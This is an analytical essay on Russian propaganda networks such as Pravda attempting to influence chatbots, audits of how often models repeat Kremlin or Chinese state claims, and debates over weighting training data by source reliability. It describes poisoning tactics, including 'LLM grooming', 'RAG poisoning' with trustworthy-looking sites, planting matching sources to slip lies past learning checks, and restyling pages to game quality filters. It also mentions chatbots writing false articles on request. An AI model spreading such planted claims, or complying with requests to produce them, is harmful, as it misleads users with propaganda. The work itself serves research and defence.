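They estimated that the network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year. They counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites posted in 48 hours in early 2025, multiplied the average of 213 by 97 sites, and scaled that up to a year. More than half of the sampled articles came from the Serbian-language site, and without it the same method gives about 2 million. But the site for the United States, which was not in the sample, posted 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. The true total could therefore be much higher or lower.

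Hardly anyone reads these articles on the network's own pages. The site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer.

### Who the articles are for

The American Sunlight Project considered three motives, which could all apply at once. The network's managers might want to influence language models, to flood the internet so that more people and websites pick up their content, or to make claims more believable by having people see them in several places. The researchers thought automated programs were the most likely audience because the sites are so hard for people to use. The sites have no search function, scrolling often fails, and machine translation produces errors such as "BRIKS" for the BRICS countries. The researchers coined the term "LLM grooming" for the suspected strategy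 of influencing language models.

Their inference is reasonable but indirect, because sites built to attract search engines would look much the same. The researchers also say that the network appeared in February 2023, soon after ChatGPT, but elsewhere in their report they date its founding to early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who became a propagandist in Moscow. He told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that at least one propagandist had the idea of influencing AI this way, but not that the managers of the Pravda network did.

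A propaganda network might also publish millions of articles to impress its sponsor, even if they never change a model's answer. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, note that Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

### Training and live search

A website can influence a chatbot through training, if the developer's data includes its pages, or through retrieval, if the chatbot finds them in a web search. A developer can stop retrieval from a known propaganda site by blocking its address. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), argues that once false text has shaped a model's weights, the only fix is a full retraining. That is probably too strong, since further training repaired much of the damage in Tian and Rizoiu's experiment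 with false capitals.

A chatbot's reply alone seldom shows where a claim came from. One false story in the audits is that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, spent Western military aid on a mountain retreat that Hitler had used. If a chatbot confirms this and links to a Pravda page, the link shows that the chatbot found the page, but the model might have given the same answer without it. If there is no link, the model may have read the page without citing it, learned the story in training, or agreed with a leading question. Even if it learned the story in training, the source could have been the outlet that Pravda copied.

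Researchers could learn more by asking the same question with web search switched off. If the false claim disappeared, retrieval was probably responsible. If it remained, they would need to ask similar questions about freshly invented stories to see how often the model agrees with claims it has never seen. The two best-known audits tested finished chatbots and made neither comparison. Researchers can also check dates, because a model cannot have learned a story in training if the story appeared after its training data ended.

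### Why two audits disagreed

Sadeghi and Blachez conducted one of these audits for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. According to Daly, a reporter for United24 Media, they asked each chatbot about each story three times, as an innocent user, as a user asking a leading question and as a malign user. This produced 450 answers. The Decoder reported that 33.5% repeated the false story, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive. Seven of the chatbots cited Pravda articles.

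The 33% figure combines different kinds of failure, though it is often taken as a measure of how deeply propaganda has penetrated chatbots. If a malign user asks for a false article and the chatbot writes one, that shows the chatbot is too compliant, not that it believes the story. Alyukov and colleagues also criticize NewsGuard for publishing neither its full prompts nor its coding scheme, and for counting toward the 33% some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. The last criticism is hard to assess because the scoring had a separate category for debunked claims.

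In their own audit, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, researchers in Manchester and Bern asked four chatbots 13 plain yes-or-no questions, four times each in each city, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of those 34 cast doubt on the claim, but about ten presented the Pravda site among "conflicting reports", and only one clearly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

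The citations depended on how obscure the question was:

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims, such as NATO forces fighting in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| Very specific claims found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

The researchers attribute this to data voids, which are topics that few reliable pages cover. For example, a chatbot that searches for a supposed Pentagon laboratory in Armenia may find little except fabricated stories about it. The researchers conclude that data voids rather than successful grooming explain most of the citations.

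However, the data-void and grooming explanations are compatible. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies everything. But copying everything will fill many voids anyway. The researchers also expected successful grooming to produce citations on all kinds of topics, though planted training text, too, should work best where little other text contradicts it.

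The explanation also accounts for the citations better than the false answers. Gemini never cited Pravda but produced 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 Pravda citations but rarely supported the claims. Gemini's errors might have come from training, from pages it did not cite or from guessing, and the audit cannot show which.

### The newest audits

Audits from 2026 disagree even more. In October, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics chosen for their lack of mainstream coverage. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), about seven in ten answers from each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. Demos, a British think tank, analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian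 organization whose name resembles that of a human rights charity. About one in six answers supported the claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

| Audit | What the researchers asked about | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories, in three styles of prompt | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions | 5% |
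| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned organization | About 17%, with a further 31% using the claims without naming their origin |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% |

These rates don't show a trend over time, because the questions differ too much. They mostly show that chatbots do worst when researchers choose topics with no reliable coverage. Because researchers choose the topics, the rates can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user would see propaganda.

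*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a much larger study that addresses that problem. In its automated audits, published in December in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work suggested. The difference held for questions about specific Kremlin narratives and was larger for general questions about Ukraine. When chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro blame the earlier, more alarming results mainly on small samples, but the choice of topics probably mattered at least as much, because a larger sample of obscure questions would still give a high rate.

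Users also sometimes get propaganda because they ask for it. Most chatbots give people access to Russian state outlets that the European Union has banned, according to a Reporters Without Borders investigation described in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). This access is a failure to enforce sanctions and isn't evidence of what a model learned from its training data.

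### From the web into training data

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that many developers use as raw material for training. DFRLab found only 37 English-language Pravda pages in the archive in November 2024, but about 40,000 a year later. The English Pravda site gives crawlers a sitemap, a list of its pages that makes them easy to copy in bulk.

The chatbots that NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues audited in early 2025 could have learned almost nothing from English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl, because hardly any were there yet. Training could still have played a part, since developers also run their own crawlers and Pravda publishes in other languages, but retrieval is the more likely explanation for the Pravda links in those audits.

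The 40,000 pages are also few compared with the propaganda that Pravda copies. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state-run and state-funded media in FineWeb, a filtered training corpus made from Common Crawl. This total covers crawls from 2013 to 2025 and includes repeated copies, so the comparison is rough. Still, a model has far more opportunity to absorb Kremlin narratives from RT and similar outlets than from the Pravda network.

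These pages had already passed FineWeb's quality filters, so ordinary filtering does not remove state media. FineWeb also removes duplicates only within each crawl, so an article that Common Crawl archives in several months can appear several times. Removing duplicates across all crawls would have cut the 118 million state media articles in the researchers' dataset to 58 million.

State media make up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl, but the share is much higher in some smaller languages, reaching 7.8% in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur. The share of English state media pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% by mid-2025. Much of the recent rise occurred because independent broadcasters, such as public-service media, blocked crawlers while controlled outlets mostly did not. The researchers applied 2025 ratings to every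 year, but the rise is similar with 2022 ratings (33% to 82%).

It is unclear how many developers deliberately remove propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded known disinformation sites and filtered Russian-language text on topics where Russian law suppresses dissent. They knew of no earlier model for which Russian state propaganda had been filtered this way. A filter that blocks the Pravda network's web addresses would still miss the same text on other sites.

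### Signs that models absorb it

DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, had trained on particular articles by giving it the opening of each one and letting it continue. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 RT article promoting a false story about US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times that year. The model also reproduced a press release from Chinese state television.

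Meta's model failed to reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, a site in the Russian influence campaign Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab takes this as evidence that text in Common Crawl does not always reach a model. That is true in general, but the test can't show that Meta filtered the site out, because a model can train on a page without memorizing it. Memorization may depend more on how often a single article is repeated than on the number of different pages.

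DFRLab could not test the Pravda network in this way, because Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed. The claim that propaganda has "already" compromised training data is therefore better supported for RT than for Pravda. Even for RT, a model can recite an article without treating its claims as true, and the researchers did not report whether its answers to users would describe the laboratories as real.

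The strongest evidence that state media can change a model's answers comes from China. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, another public training corpus, with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) shared long passages with these articles, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions.

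The researchers then continued pretraining a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, or random web text. All three sets made the model's answers in Chinese more favorable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favorable answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000, it denied that China was an autocracy, whereas the model trained on random web text still said it was.

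The comparison with unscripted news shows that training on Chinese text or on the same events does not fully explain the effect. But the experiment added the articles in a concentrated dose to a model that had seen little Chinese. Developers of commercial models mix such text with trillions of other tokens, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models but could not isolate the cause. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions, with both translated into one language. They judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China 75.3% of the time, but only about half the time for questions unrelated to China. Across 37 countries, where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favorably in the national language than in English. Messing (2026), one of the researchers,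 repeated the main tests on newer models and found the same patterns. The newer models also completed state media phrases more often than the older ones. Other differences between languages could contribute to the gap, but these results and the training experiment together make it likely that state media have influenced commercial models.

### What reaches users

None of these audits measured whether a chatbot's answer changed what anyone believed. The results for state media come closest to ordinary use, because Waight and colleagues also tested real questions that people had put to ChatGPT and to Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models were again more favorable in Chinese, so people who ask about Chinese politics in Chinese probably receive slanted answers.

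Exposure to the Pravda network through chatbots is probably much rarer. Someone has to ask about a poorly covered story, and the chatbot has to find a Pravda page and repeat its claim as fact. A journalist or official who checks a strange rumour is more likely to get such an answer than someone who asks how the war began. The network can also reach people without a chatbot. For example, VIGINUM found that Wikipedia editors had cited its articles.

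### Volume without authority

The Pravda sites don't look authoritative, so they are a useful test of whether volume alone is enough to get a source cited. In live search, it seems to be enough only when few other pages cover the claim. Chatbots in the Harvard audit cited Pravda on obscure claims but never on the widely debunked ones. Although the network publishes constantly about NATO and Ukraine, it did not displace established news coverage in these tests.

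An attacker competing with established coverage may need to look more respectable. Demos describes a tactic it calls "RAG poisoning" (after retrieval-augmented generation, which adds retrieved text to a prompt), in which propagandists put false material on trustworthy-looking sites so that chatbots will rely on it. Li, Haider and colleagues found that retrieving official state media can also make chatbots less accurate. In their experiment on disputed territories, adding state media to the prompt lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2.

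Volume alone may be enough to influence a model during training. The laboratory studies of planted text found effects even when the text did not imitate trusted sources. In CulturaX, only 12% of the documents that matched Chinese state text came from known government or news sites, so most copies no longer had an official web address. Waight and colleagues suggest that models learn especially easily from large amounts of consistently worded text, above all in languages with little other text. The Pravda network publishes a large amount of repetitive text, and its sites appear to confirm one another.

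But volume has to survive filtering first, and many of the network's duplicated, badly translated pages may not.

Researchers could now test this directly for the Pravda network by comparing two models from the same developer, one whose training data ended before the network's rapid growth in Common Crawl in 2025 and one whose data ended after it. With web search off, they would ask both models about false stories that appeared in a given language only on Pravda sites, and about similar stories that appeared equally often on RT. If the newer model accepted the Pravda stories more often than the older one, volume alone would probably have been enough. If it accepted only the RT stories more often, RT's reputation or the better quality of its pages must have made the difference.

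## Should training text be weighted by reliability, and who decides?

Developers already give some training text more weight. They discard most of the web pages they collect, repeat some of the remainder, and decide how much to take from each kind of source. These decisions affect which claims a model sees most often, but developers seldom base them on which claims are true. They could also weight text by reliability, but someone would have to judge which sources are reliable.

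### How developers weight text now

If document i has the weight wᵢ and the model's loss on it is Lᵢ, weighted training minimizes

w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …

A filter that removes a document sets its weight to 0. Seven copies of a document in the training data give it a weight of about 7, though the model learns less from the later copies than from the first few.

Repeating some documents can change which claim appears most often in the training data. In the earlier example, 70 documents gave a person's birthplace as Lyon and 30 gave it as Nice. If the Nice documents come from favored pages and appear seven times each, while the Lyon documents appear once, the training data gives Nice 210 times and Lyon 70 times. A model that only matches frequencies would then give Nice a probability of 75%.

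Ettinger and colleagues describe the whole process of filtering and weighting web text for Olmo 3. They began with 252.6 billion web documents and removed 84.6% with simple rules, such as a list of blocked addresses and limits on length. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. One small classifier then sorted the documents into 24 topics, and another scored their quality. For each topic, the researchers used a curve to set how many copies of a document to include based on its quality rank. In their example, the bottom 40% of documents get no copies and the top 5% get seven.

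To decide how much text to take from each source and topic, they trained many small models on different mixtures and estimated which mixture would do best on tests of mathematics, programming and question answering. The table compares the text they had with the text they used.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the training mix | Average uses of each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.6 |
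| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.8 |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Web pages about mathematics | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.7 |

The mix repeats mathematics pages several times but leaves out about a third of the Wikipedia text. These proportions depend on the tests used to choose the mix, so they aren't evidence of how accurate Wikipedia is. When the researchers changed which tests counted most, the best mix changed too.

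The quality score doesn't measure accuracy either. The classifier learned to tell ordinary web text apart from chatbot-style answers and posts on a forum for simple explanations, so it favors pages that read like a helpful explanation. Another popular filter, from a dataset called FineWeb-Edu, scores pages from 0 to 5 for how educational they seem. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that a threshold of 3 kept 5.8% of web documents and a threshold of 2 kept 20.3%, so the choice between them affected about one document in seven.

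Developers who decide against weighting still inherit other people's choices. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model whose developers drew on every source at the same rate and repeated none of the text. But they built its web data from collections that other teams had already filtered for quality.

### Scoring accuracy, sources and single claims

A few filters are designed to measure accuracy. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes one that scores each page separately for factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, and keeps it only if all three scores are above the median. The scorer is a language model with 4 billion weights that reads passages of 512 tokens. It can mark down a claim that conflicts with what it learned in training, but it cannot check an unfamiliar one. In one run, the researchers accidentally set the thresholds at about the 42nd percentile for accuracy and the 70th for structure,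 which made the filter stricter about structure than about accuracy.

Other scores use signs of care that a program can count. *DataRecycle* (2026) rates web pages by their citations, density of information and neutrality of style. The citation part is

citation score = tanh((links + κ × academic references) / τ)

The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off just below 1, so each extra citation adds less. If κ is 2 and τ is 10, a page with four links and three academic references scores 0.76, and ten more references raise that to 0.995. The researchers caution that their overall trust score is not the probability that a particular claim is correct. Someone planting a falsehood could also add references to raise the page's score.

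Weighting a whole page gives its one false sentence the same weight as its nine true ones. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes filtering fine-tuning data claim by claim instead. It compares a filter that removed claims without support in outside documents with one that removed claims the model itself seemed to treat as false. The second filter left data with fewer supported claims, but the model trained on that data wrote more accurately, as judged by the same documents.

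Training on claims that a model doesn't already believe may make it more likely to assert things it doesn't know. The second filter also removed more text, which may have affected the result. In any case, a filter based on a model's existing beliefs does little to teach it anything new, and it will preserve the model's existing mistakes.

### Making a model check evidence before it learns

*Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) studied this problem in models that keep learning from a stream of claims after release. Some recent methods for such learning choose the claims with the highest loss, meaning the ones most surprising to the model. But if a model has already learned a fact, a lie about it will also have a high loss, so these methods can select the lie.

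The researchers trained only a small adapter added to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The training stream contained 400 true facts about invented people, along with lies. Half the lies were about invented people, and half contradicted real facts that the model knew. The model absorbed 99% to 100% of the lies about known facts when it learned from surprising claims, and 89% when it learned from randomly chosen claims.

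They then added checks before the learning step. The first was a judge that approved or rejected each claim. The model learned nearly every lie the judge approved and few other lies, so it was only as reliable as the judge.

The second check used the original model's own beliefs:

gap = surprise at the claim − surprise at the model's own answer

Both terms are average losses per token. The researchers held back any claim with a gap of at least 6, meaning the model gave the claim's tokens, on average, roughly 400 times less probability than the tokens of its own answer. In one test, this held back 76% of the lies about known facts, but also 27% of the true new facts. It held back 29% of the lies about invented people, hardly more than the share of true facts, because the model had learned nothing about those people that a lie could contradict.

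The check was even worse for facts that change. If a country elects a new president, a true report of it contradicts what the model learned earlier, just as a lie would. The check held back 77% of lies about known facts and 75% of legitimate updates, so it detected contradiction rather than falsehood.

The third check, called the evidence route, let a held-back claim through if a trusted source stated the same thing. In the runs below, 30% of the new claims were lies, half of the true claims had a source, and a simulated judge was right 90% of the time.

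| Checks | True updates learned | New facts learned | Lies about known facts believed | Lies per 1,000 claims used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 90% | 81% | 18% | 44 |
| Judge and conflict check | 24% | 60% | 7% | 32 |
| Judge, conflict check and evidence route | 62% | 72% | 9% | 24 |

These results depend on attackers being unable to plant sources. When the researchers planted a matching source for 30% of the lies about known facts, the extra check let more lies in. The full system accepted 65 lies per 1,000 claims, compared with 41 for the judge alone.

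Real language models were stricter judges than the simulated one. Phi-4, with 14 billion weights, accepted 99% of true new facts that had a source and none that lacked one. It accepted only 30% of legitimate updates with a source, even though it was told that the source was correct. Metales and Grabenheinrich tested models with at most 3 billion weights, on single-sentence facts, so the percentages may not apply to larger models or longer documents. But an attacker could still plant sources to mislead a larger model.

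### What weighting could gain

Weighting training text by reliability can reduce errors because models closely match the frequencies of claims in that text. Suppose 60 careless pages give the wrong date for an event and 40 careful pages give the right one. A model that only matches frequencies gives the right date a probability of 40%. If the developer cuts the weight of the careless pages to a quarter, this probability rises to 40 / (40 + 15), or about 73%.

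Giving careless pages a lower weight reduces what a model learns from them, even if the model never learns to distrust them. Implicit meta-learning might produce such distrust, but the experiments with disclaimers suggest that developers can't count on it.

If a developer keeps only a tenth of the pages on which anyone can post, an attacker has to post a false claim in about ten times as many comments to get the same number into the training data. Keeping fewer of these pages doesn't help if the attacker can plant the claim on a page with a high weight.

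Weighting by reliability could also make developers' choices easier to criticize. Olmo 3's quality filter already determines whose writing counts in training, but its name doesn't make clear what it measures. If developers published a reliability score for each source, outsiders could dispute the scores. Outsiders know about the accidental thresholds in *Edu-QuRating* only because the researchers reported them.

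The usual evidence that filters improve models consists mostly of test scores, so it supports this case less than it may seem to. According to *Gaperon* (2025), one widely used quality filter ranks text that resembles test questions so highly that keeping only the top 5% of documents makes leaked test questions about 20 times as common. A model trained on those documents may score better partly because it has seen the answers.

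*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality filters help because they remove the worst text, not because the text they keep resembles the examples of good text. If the same is true of reliability, developers could get most of the benefit by giving clearly unreliable sources less weight, without ranking the respectable ones.

### What weighting could cost

Weighting training text by reliability can suppress correct minority views, and the risk is greatest when a developer scores claims by how well they fit the consensus. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused most of them, and in 2005 they won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. If a developer had weighted a 1984 corpus by agreement with medical textbooks, their work would have received less weight. Weighting by source would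 have done less harm, since *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published their findings that year.

Some people's testimony may also disappear from the training data. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues ran the quality filter used for GPT-3 on articles from US high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate an article highly if it came from a larger school in a wealthier, better-educated and more urban area. Its ratings did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary acclaim. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites this among the evidence that quality filters systematically exclude certain communities and topics.

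The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when people give a speaker less credit because of prejudice about who the speaker is. A filter can have the same effect without any prejudice if it uses writing style as a sign of reliability. It can also exclude valuable evidence, because the best witnesses to working conditions in a poor district or a massacre that a government denies may be people who publish in informal prose on obscure sites.

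Attackers can also exploit a scoring system. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information, then ran both versions through three filters for educational content. Between 5% and just over 7% of the pages, depending on the filter, passed only after the rewrite. They tested one filter on 26 subjects, and it gave the rewritten pages a higher average score in every subject.

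A reliability score would give propagandists a stronger incentive to place false claims on highly rated sites. If text from the top sources is repeated seven times in training and other text appears once, one false sentence on a top site would appear as often as seven copies posted elsewhere. Political pressure would also focus on the list of ratings, since changing it might change every model that used it.

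Finally, a model that has seen little false text may be bad at recognizing it. For example, a model can't explain why a conspiracy theory is wrong without having learned what the theory's supporters say. This is a reason not to remove unreliable text altogether, but developers could still give it less weight. They could also keep the text and mark it, with its web address or by editing the gradient as Penman did, though no one has yet shown that either method can teach a large model to distrust unreliable pages in ordinary pretraining.

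### Sources that vouch for one another

An automatic system might score a source by how often it agrees with other sources. This fails when some of them copy one another. Suppose ten websites answer the same 100 questions. Six copy a single text, which is right on 50. The other four work independently and are each right on 90. The six copies always give the majority answer, because they outnumber the other sites. An independent site gives that answer on about 45 of the 50 questions that the copies get right and on at most a few of the others, so the most accurate sites get the lowest scores.

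If the system then gives high-scoring sites more weight and recalculates the scores, the copies gain even more influence. Training has a similar weakness because, as Krestnikov argues, a coherent set of false claims can pass through unfiltered.

In 1748, David Hume argued that people are justified in believing testimony because they have observed that it usually matches the facts. C. A. J. Coady replied in his 1992 book *Testimony* that no one has personally checked more than a tiny part of what they believe from others, and that most of the supposed observations are themselves reports. A person can at least check a weather report by looking out of the window, but a model in pretraining can compare text with almost nothing except other text.

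One partial solution is to base reliability scores on checks that don't depend on what other sources wrote, such as running a program, working through a proof or waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. These checks work for a limited range of claims.

The other approach is to count independent lines of evidence instead of pages. Suppose five sites are each wrong 20% of the time. If they err independently, the chance that all five are wrong about the same thing is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If four of them copy the fifth, the chance is still 20%. Metales and Grabenheinrich propose such a rule for deciding what a model may learn, and compare it to the *mutawatir* report in Islamic scholarship. Scholars accept a report about the Prophet Muhammad as *mutawatir* only if it comes through so many independent chains of narrators that collusion is implausible.

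For web text, someone would have to establish who copied whom. Deduplication software finds near-identical pages, but not two articles that paraphrase the same press release.

### Why one score per source is too crude

Suppose a website is right about chemistry 95% of the time and about politics 60% of the time, and 90% of its claims are about chemistry. Its average accuracy is 91.5%, so a developer who uses this single score will trust the site's political claims far too much.

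Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, faced this difficulty when they built Learn2Discern, a test of whether models give more weight to reliable sources. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news outlet had given a particular figure. The figure was sometimes right and sometimes off by as much as a factor of three in either direction. They compared the change in each model's answer with the outlet's reliability rating, which they drew from several existing sets of ratings.

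The models barely distinguished between outlets. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.03 with an outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect one. Larger and newer models were better at telling accurate figures from inaccurate ones, but not at telling reliable outlets from unreliable ones. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025.

Ashkinaze and colleagues used only news outlets, because these cover many subjects. They note that Drugs.com is more credible about medicines than about films, but that nobody has large-scale ratings by both source and claim. Scoring their 132 outlets separately on Olmo 3's 24 topics would take 3,168 scores. Basing each score on 20 fact-checked claims would require more than 63,000 checks, and the outlets are only a tiny fraction of the sites in a web corpus.

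A source's record may not apply equally to everything it says, even within one subject. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* describes an experiment in which six models read about an invented village where two people forecast the river's level. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The two then endorsed explanations of local events, such as that a summer fever came from goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground.

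In five of the models, belief in a natural explanation was 18 to 30 points out of 100 higher when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the worse one did. For spiritual explanations, the difference was less than 6 points. The models initially gave spiritual explanations almost no credence, which limited the effect an endorsement could have. But in a version of the story where villagers took spirits for granted, the forecasters' track records still affected belief in natural explanations more than belief in spiritual ones in four of those five models.

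All six models also gave the forecaster's record less weight on natural explanations when he credited his success to a river spirit than when he said he read a marked post, even though his forecasts were identical.

It makes sense to limit how much a source's good record in one subject counts in others, but it is hard to know where to set the limit. Skill at predicting a river's level may help no more with diagnosing a fever than with identifying a ghost. The models' behavior shows how much a single reliability score leaves out, but because it all occurred within a prompt, it doesn't show that they draw the same boundaries when they learn from training documents.

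### Developers and rating firms

Developers are the obvious people to decide, because they already make these choices and can see the whole corpus, test a weighting before using it and correct it in the next model. The main objection is that they have a stake in how some text is weighted, such as claims about their products, competitors and political allies, and outsiders usually can't see what they did. *Olmo 3* and *OPEN-1B* show that developers can publish their data mixtures, but publishing them doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

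A rating firm can judge reliability somewhat independently. NewsGuard employs journalists to rate news sites on standards such as whether they correct errors and disclose who owns them. Such ratings exist for thousands of sites, and researchers use them for comparison. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), for example, compares how models classify 7,715 English-language news sites with NewsGuard's ratings. Different sets of ratings also largely agree, which is why Ashkinaze and colleagues could combine them.

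But that agreement may come partly from shared assumptions about what good journalism looks like. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) describes the ratings of another organization, Media Bias/Fact Check, as contested and centred on the English-speaking world, and treats them as one professional standard rather than the truth about any outlet. The firms rate publishers, but most training text comes from blogs, forums, shops and other pages they have never examined. NewsGuard also publishes audits of chatbots, so a developer that bought its ratings would be a customer of a firm that grades its chatbot.

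### Wikipedia and Grokipedia

Volunteer editors on the English Wikipedia keep a public list of sources whose reliability they have repeatedly debated. Entries link to those discussions and range from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", the status editors gave the *Daily Mail* in 2017. Editors can also rate a source by subject, and they list Fox News's coverage of politics and science separately from its other coverage. No other candidate for rating training sources both publishes its reasons and varies its ratings by type of claim.

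However, editors made the list to decide what an encyclopedia may cite, and its standards don't suit every kind of training text. A personal diary is a poor source for an encyclopedia but an excellent record of how someone lived. The editors are also a self-selected group, and their judgments about political outlets are among the most disputed. If developers used the list to weight trillions of tokens, people would have a much stronger incentive to organize campaigns to sway its discussions.

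Grokipedia shows that there may be no neutral reference work that everyone accepts. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, which Musk considers politically biased. The company's model Grok writes the articles, and readers can suggest changes but not make them. A rival encyclopedia could be useful if it exposed errors that Wikipedia's editors had agreed to leave in place.

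Using Grokipedia to judge training text, though, makes the circularity problem worse. Its articles depend on what Grok learned from its training data and found on the web, so a later model trained to favor them would learn some of the earlier model's mistakes. Many of its first articles also closely followed Wikipedia's, so where the two encyclopedias agree, they may amount to a single source.

### Governments

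A government can force developers to disclose their choices, which no rating firm or group of volunteers can do. It can also answer to voters. But governments are parties to many of the disputes a model has to describe, and the studies of state media show what can happen when a government controls much of the text.

The United States has used its power as a customer through a July 2025 executive order that required federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order also named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological bias, as law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains.

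*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies. The instructions require a model to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They also bar its developer from deliberately building in partisan judgments. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The instructions expire in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

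The rules apply only to what agencies buy, and they don't prescribe weights for sources. At a minimum, agencies must ask vendors for documents such as a summary of the training process. They may also ask what a developer did in pretraining that affected factual accuracy, which would include reliability weighting. But a vendor could have trouble showing that a list of trusted news outlets was neutral. If the list favored outlets on one side of politics because they made fewer errors, an official could call it either truth-seeking or partisan.

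Agencies have begun to apply the instructions. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a document on the two principles for its purchases. Draft contract terms for the whole federal government still included the principles in August, when the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organizations called the requirements ill-defined and asked for their removal.

The European Union has focused on disclosure. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027. The Act lets the European Commission enforce the duty from August 2026. Under the Commission's template, most developers are to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content.

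A list of domains would help outsiders see whether a propaganda site had contributed a large share of the data. They would learn little from it about weighting, because the template doesn't require developers to explain how they scored pages for quality or how often they repeated each one. Two models with the same list could have learned from those sites in very different proportions. Requiring developers to publish average weights by domain and topic would provide this information without making a government decide which sources are right.

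### Users

Users, who bear the consequences of wrong answers, seem to want models to take reliability into account. Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 people in the United States who used language models. Most agreed that a model should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one, and said they would trust and use a model less if it didn't. But the survey didn't ask them to rate any sources, and it is harder to agree on which sources are reliable than on this principle.

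Letting users teach a model directly is risky. Metales and Grabenheinrich recall a chatbot released in 2016 that learned from its users and was corrupted within a day. An organized group could also corrupt a reliability score by voting together.

Users' choice also has a technical limit. Everyone shares the same model weights, so two people who disagree about a newspaper's reliability would need separate training runs for it to count differently in pretraining. They can each choose how much it counts when the model searches for documents to answer a question.

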